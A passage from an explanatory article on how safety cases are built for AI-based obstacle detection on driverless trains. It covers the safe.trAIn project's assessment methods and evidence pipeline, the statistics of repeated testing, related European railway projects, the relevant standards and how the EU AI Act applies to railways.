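- **Heat maps.** These show which parts of an image most influenced the network, but people can interpret them differently. Siemens Mobility calculates the overlap between the heat map and the label to make the result more objective. A high overlap still does not explain how the network used those pixels.
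- **Redundancy.** The project considered combining dissimilar detection methods but did not put this into practice. The detectors in its test system were all AI-based. Röhrig found it unclear whether combining the components improved performance at all.
- **Tools.** Nobody examined whether the software used to develop the networks was itself reliable enough.

Railway engineers put a tool in category T3 if its errors can get into the finished product, as a compiler's can. TÜV NORD points out that such tools matter much more for AI, because a network's behaviour comes from the training process rather than written code. Suppose a program that resizes the training images shifts every mask by two pixels. The network learns the shifted masks, and if the developers prepare the test images with the same program, the test will not reveal the error.

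The assessors also needed somewhere to record known faults. In conventional software, a programmer can usually correct a fault and check what else the change affects. Retraining a network to correct one failure may cause others, so developers sometimes find a dangerous failure that they cannot remove. The project added a "Section 2½" to the technical safety report for these failures, but somebody still has to decide whether the train is safe enough with them.

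Both companies observe that assessing AI involves less checking against rules and more individual expert judgement. Röhrig adds that the result depends heavily on the assessors' expertise, and that other projects cannot simply adopt the procedure. He considers the basic method promising if developers apply it more fully and precisely. The next project would therefore need better detection and stronger evidence for each measure, as well as more complete documents.

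### How the pipeline renews the evidence

A safety case for a learned component soon goes out of date because developers keep adding data and retraining. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) outlines the project's answer, which combines MLOps with the railway life cycle of EN 50126 and the steps for building a safety case. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the practice of automating the training, testing and release of learned software.

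Meller and colleagues describe how the project implemented this. When a developer changes the data or the model, it works roughly as follows:

1. A central store supplies the test data and the new model.
2. A scheduling program prepares the data and runs the tests.
3. The software calculates the metrics.
4. It saves the results in the store and sends them to nLoop, a safety case program from the project partner Edge Case Research. Developers can set thresholds there, and the program updates the parts of the safety case that depend on the results.

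They report that the project showed that this worked for a change to a model. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Engel and Ortmeier, 2025) describes a separate platform that another partner built for standardised tests of AI models.

The pipeline can repeat a measurement, but people still have to interpret the result, choose the thresholds, review the design and documents, and judge whether the ODD is complete. Experts also have to interpret some metrics, such as QI², which produces three-dimensional histograms of how labels vary between similar inputs. The project demonstrated QI² on images of handwritten digits, which are much simpler than railway scenes.

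A related metric, ECS, compares pairs of examples. If two images are nearly identical but have very different labels, one of the labels may be wrong. ECS is good at finding isolated mistakes but, like confident learning, poor at finding systematic ones.

### What relabelling part of the training set would invalidate

Suppose reviewers discover that annotators stopped marking the track 400 metres ahead of the train. They correct 5,000 of the 50,000 training masks. If the developers keep the old network, its test results remain valid, but the new report on label quality describes data from which that network never learned. If they retrain it, potentially every weight changes, with these consequences:

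| Evidence | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Label reviews and quality scores | Reviewers check the corrected images; annotators take a new test if the labelling guide has changed |
| Data-quality metrics | The pipeline recalculates them |
| mIoU in each condition, robustness and reality gap tests | The pipeline repeats them with the new network |
| Heat maps and searches for weak groups | The pipeline repeats them, and experts interpret the results again |
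| Sensor fusion and runtime monitors | Engineers check whether settings based on the old network's confidence still work |
| PFD test | Testers run the new system on recorded encounters, preferably ones the developers have not seen |
| Hazard analysis, ODD and the 1% target | They remain valid unless the error has revealed a new hazard |

The test labels need checking too, since the annotators probably followed the same guide. With the camera in the earlier examples, only about 0.06% of the track's pixels lie beyond 400 metres, so the overall mIoU would barely change. A separate score for the track beyond 400 metres would be 0, because the improved network would mark track where the old test labels show none. An automatic threshold would then reject the better network. Somebody has to notice that the labels are wrong and correct them before repeating the test.

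Cheap, repeated testing creates a statistical problem too. A detector with a true PFD of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the test with 299 encounters. If developers submit five such versions and test each on new encounters, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Developers could keep the overall chance of wrongly passing the system below 5% by requiring 99% confidence in each of the five tests, but each test would then need 459 encounters without a failure. Reusing the same recordings is cheaper, but the developers gradually tune the system to them. An assurance case should therefore report every attempt, including the failures.

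The pipeline must also be reliable, because if it calculates a metric wrongly, it will repeat the error after every change. Leaving the tools unexamined therefore affects the automated evidence as well as the trained network.

### What other railway projects have produced

The German project KI-LOK tried to rely less on the network. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) describe a demonstrator with two layers. The first is a mathematical model of the train's steering system, which software can check against safety properties. The second is a program that checks the network's output while the train runs. They connected the real network and checker to a simulation and tested them on railway signals. This can show how a perception error leads to a dangerous action, which a score for a single component cannot. But a checker that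 examines reported objects cannot protect a person the network fails to report.

Zeller and Schnitzer summarise a related method by Roßbach and colleagues, also from 2024, as having four parts: describing the ODD, generating test cases, evaluating the AI component and monitoring it in operation. These parts overlap considerably with the pillars of safe.trAIn. Zeller and Schnitzer object that it is unclear whether the resulting safety case is complete, although the same is true of their own list of concerns.

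Researchers at the University of York in Britain introduced SACRED, a method for drawing up an initial safety case, in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024). A follow-up, *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), proposes analysing each route separately, because a railway line changes far less than the traffic on a road. The researchers collected over two million data points from 25 simulated runs on a line to Newcastle and used them to predict the driver's next power or brake setting. Taking the driving situation into account improved accuracy by about 5% in most situations. This result concerns driving decisions rather than obstacle detection, and it may not carry over to other routes because a railway professional helped tune the method to this one.

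They also ran a small perception check. British drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means seeing it from 220 to 440 metres away. A detector based on OSDaR23 failed to find a signal at 400 metres. OSDaR23 was not designed mainly for distant signals, so the result is weak evidence about detectors in general, but it illustrates the need for data suited to the task.

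The European project SAFEXPLAIN used a driverless train as one of its case studies. Its article *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a planned safety architecture that detects people and obstacles on the track and near the doors. The developers simulated the inputs and outputs to avoid buying expensive equipment. The article reports no detection results, so it does not show that a detector is safe.

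The projects closest to running real trains have been cautious about AI. AutomatedTrain plans to test how two regional trains of different series react to an obstacle, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme. Meller and colleagues report that its obstacle detection uses no AI. ARTE, which is studying the feasibility of GoA3 on a line in Lower Saxony, also relies mainly on conventional technology for its safety functions. Conventional methods are more likely to work on AutomatedTrain's runs to and from the sidings, where a train can travel slowly, than at 120 km/h on the open line.

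None of these projects relies on learned obstacle detection to keep a train safe without a driver. Siemens Mobility demonstrated an automated tram with obstacle-detection sensors in Potsdam in 2018, and the Berlin project BerDiBa tested AI models in real railway surroundings. These trials show that the technology can operate on a vehicle, but for approval the developers would also have to count how often it missed an obstacle and show that nobody had to step in.

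### What an approval body can use today

The safe.trAIn partners examined more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents. Most of the methods in them had been used too little in practice to support a clear recommendation at a particular SIL. An approval body therefore has to combine the existing railway rules with guidance from elsewhere.

Röhrig concludes that the European risk assessment regulation, EN 50126 and EN 50129 can still be applied unchanged to the whole train, even if some components use AI. The difficulty is with the software standard, EN 50716, which advises against using AI. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify both that choice and the absence of many activities and documents the standard requires.

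One possible source of replacement measures is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on functional safety and AI. It classifies AI by how it is used and by how far existing safety methods can deal with it. Obstacle detection belongs to the most demanding kind of use, since the software takes decisions automatically within a safety function. The technology has three classes:

- Class I: developers can meet existing safety standards.
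- Class II: they cannot fully do so, but they can identify the properties the system needs and methods to achieve them.
- Class III: no adequate set of properties and methods is known.

Approval depends largely on whether a neural network for obstacle detection belongs in Class II or Class III. LAISC can be read as an attempt to place it in Class II, but the attempt is still incomplete on the four undemonstrated concerns. Meller and colleagues conclude from the report that developers should divide the problem into smaller parts and use conventional methods wherever possible.

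Developers can also borrow measures from ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles or from VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German series on autonomous systems. But Röhrig warns against copying acceptance criteria from other sectors, because those for driver assistance in cars and for the first two levels of AI in European aviation guidance suit less demanding functions than replacing a train driver.

Railways now have two documents of their own, both produced by safe.trAIn and published in 2025. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railway applications and sets no technical requirements. DIN DKE SPEC 99004 is more useful to an assessor. It classifies operating conditions, such as infrastructure and weather, and gives a procedure for using the ODD during development. An assessor can use it to check whether the developers have described fog precisely enough and whether the tests cover that description.

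A well-written ODD does not show that the system works within it, or that the ODD covers everything the train will meet. The York researchers therefore distinguish it from an operational domain model, which lists the hazards that any system is likely to meet on a route. Comparing the two would be a good check on the ODD's coverage. If children regularly cross the track near a school and the ODD does not include them, the operator needs a fence, a lower speed or a different system.

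### How the EU AI Act applies to trains

Meller and colleagues write that the requirements of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, must be incorporated directly into the development and approval of such systems. Planning for these requirements is sensible, but their legal effect on main-line trains is indirect.

The Act divides products that already have their own safety laws into two groups. Products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, must meet its requirements for high-risk AI directly. Section B includes products under Directive (EU) 2016/797 on railway interoperability. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk AI in this group, and they do not include Articles 8 to 15, which set technical requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

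Article 106 of the AI Act amends the railway directive. The European Commission must now take the Act's technical requirements into account when it adopts certain further rules under the directive about AI safety components. These rules include the technical specifications for interoperability, which are the detailed EU requirements for trains and infrastructure. Until the Commission includes suitable requirements in them, an approval body has to base its decision on railway law. It can still use the Act as a guide, for instance when asking how the developers checked their training data.

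The Act's timetable therefore matters less for trains than for many other products. Its rules for AI in products with their own safety laws were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Neither date would by itself make Articles 8 to 15 binding on a main-line train.

Even if the Commission copied those articles into railway law, developers would still lack a numerical target, because Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The railway rules would have to either specify how often a detector may miss a person or leave each company to justify its own figure, as safe.trAIn did with its 1%.
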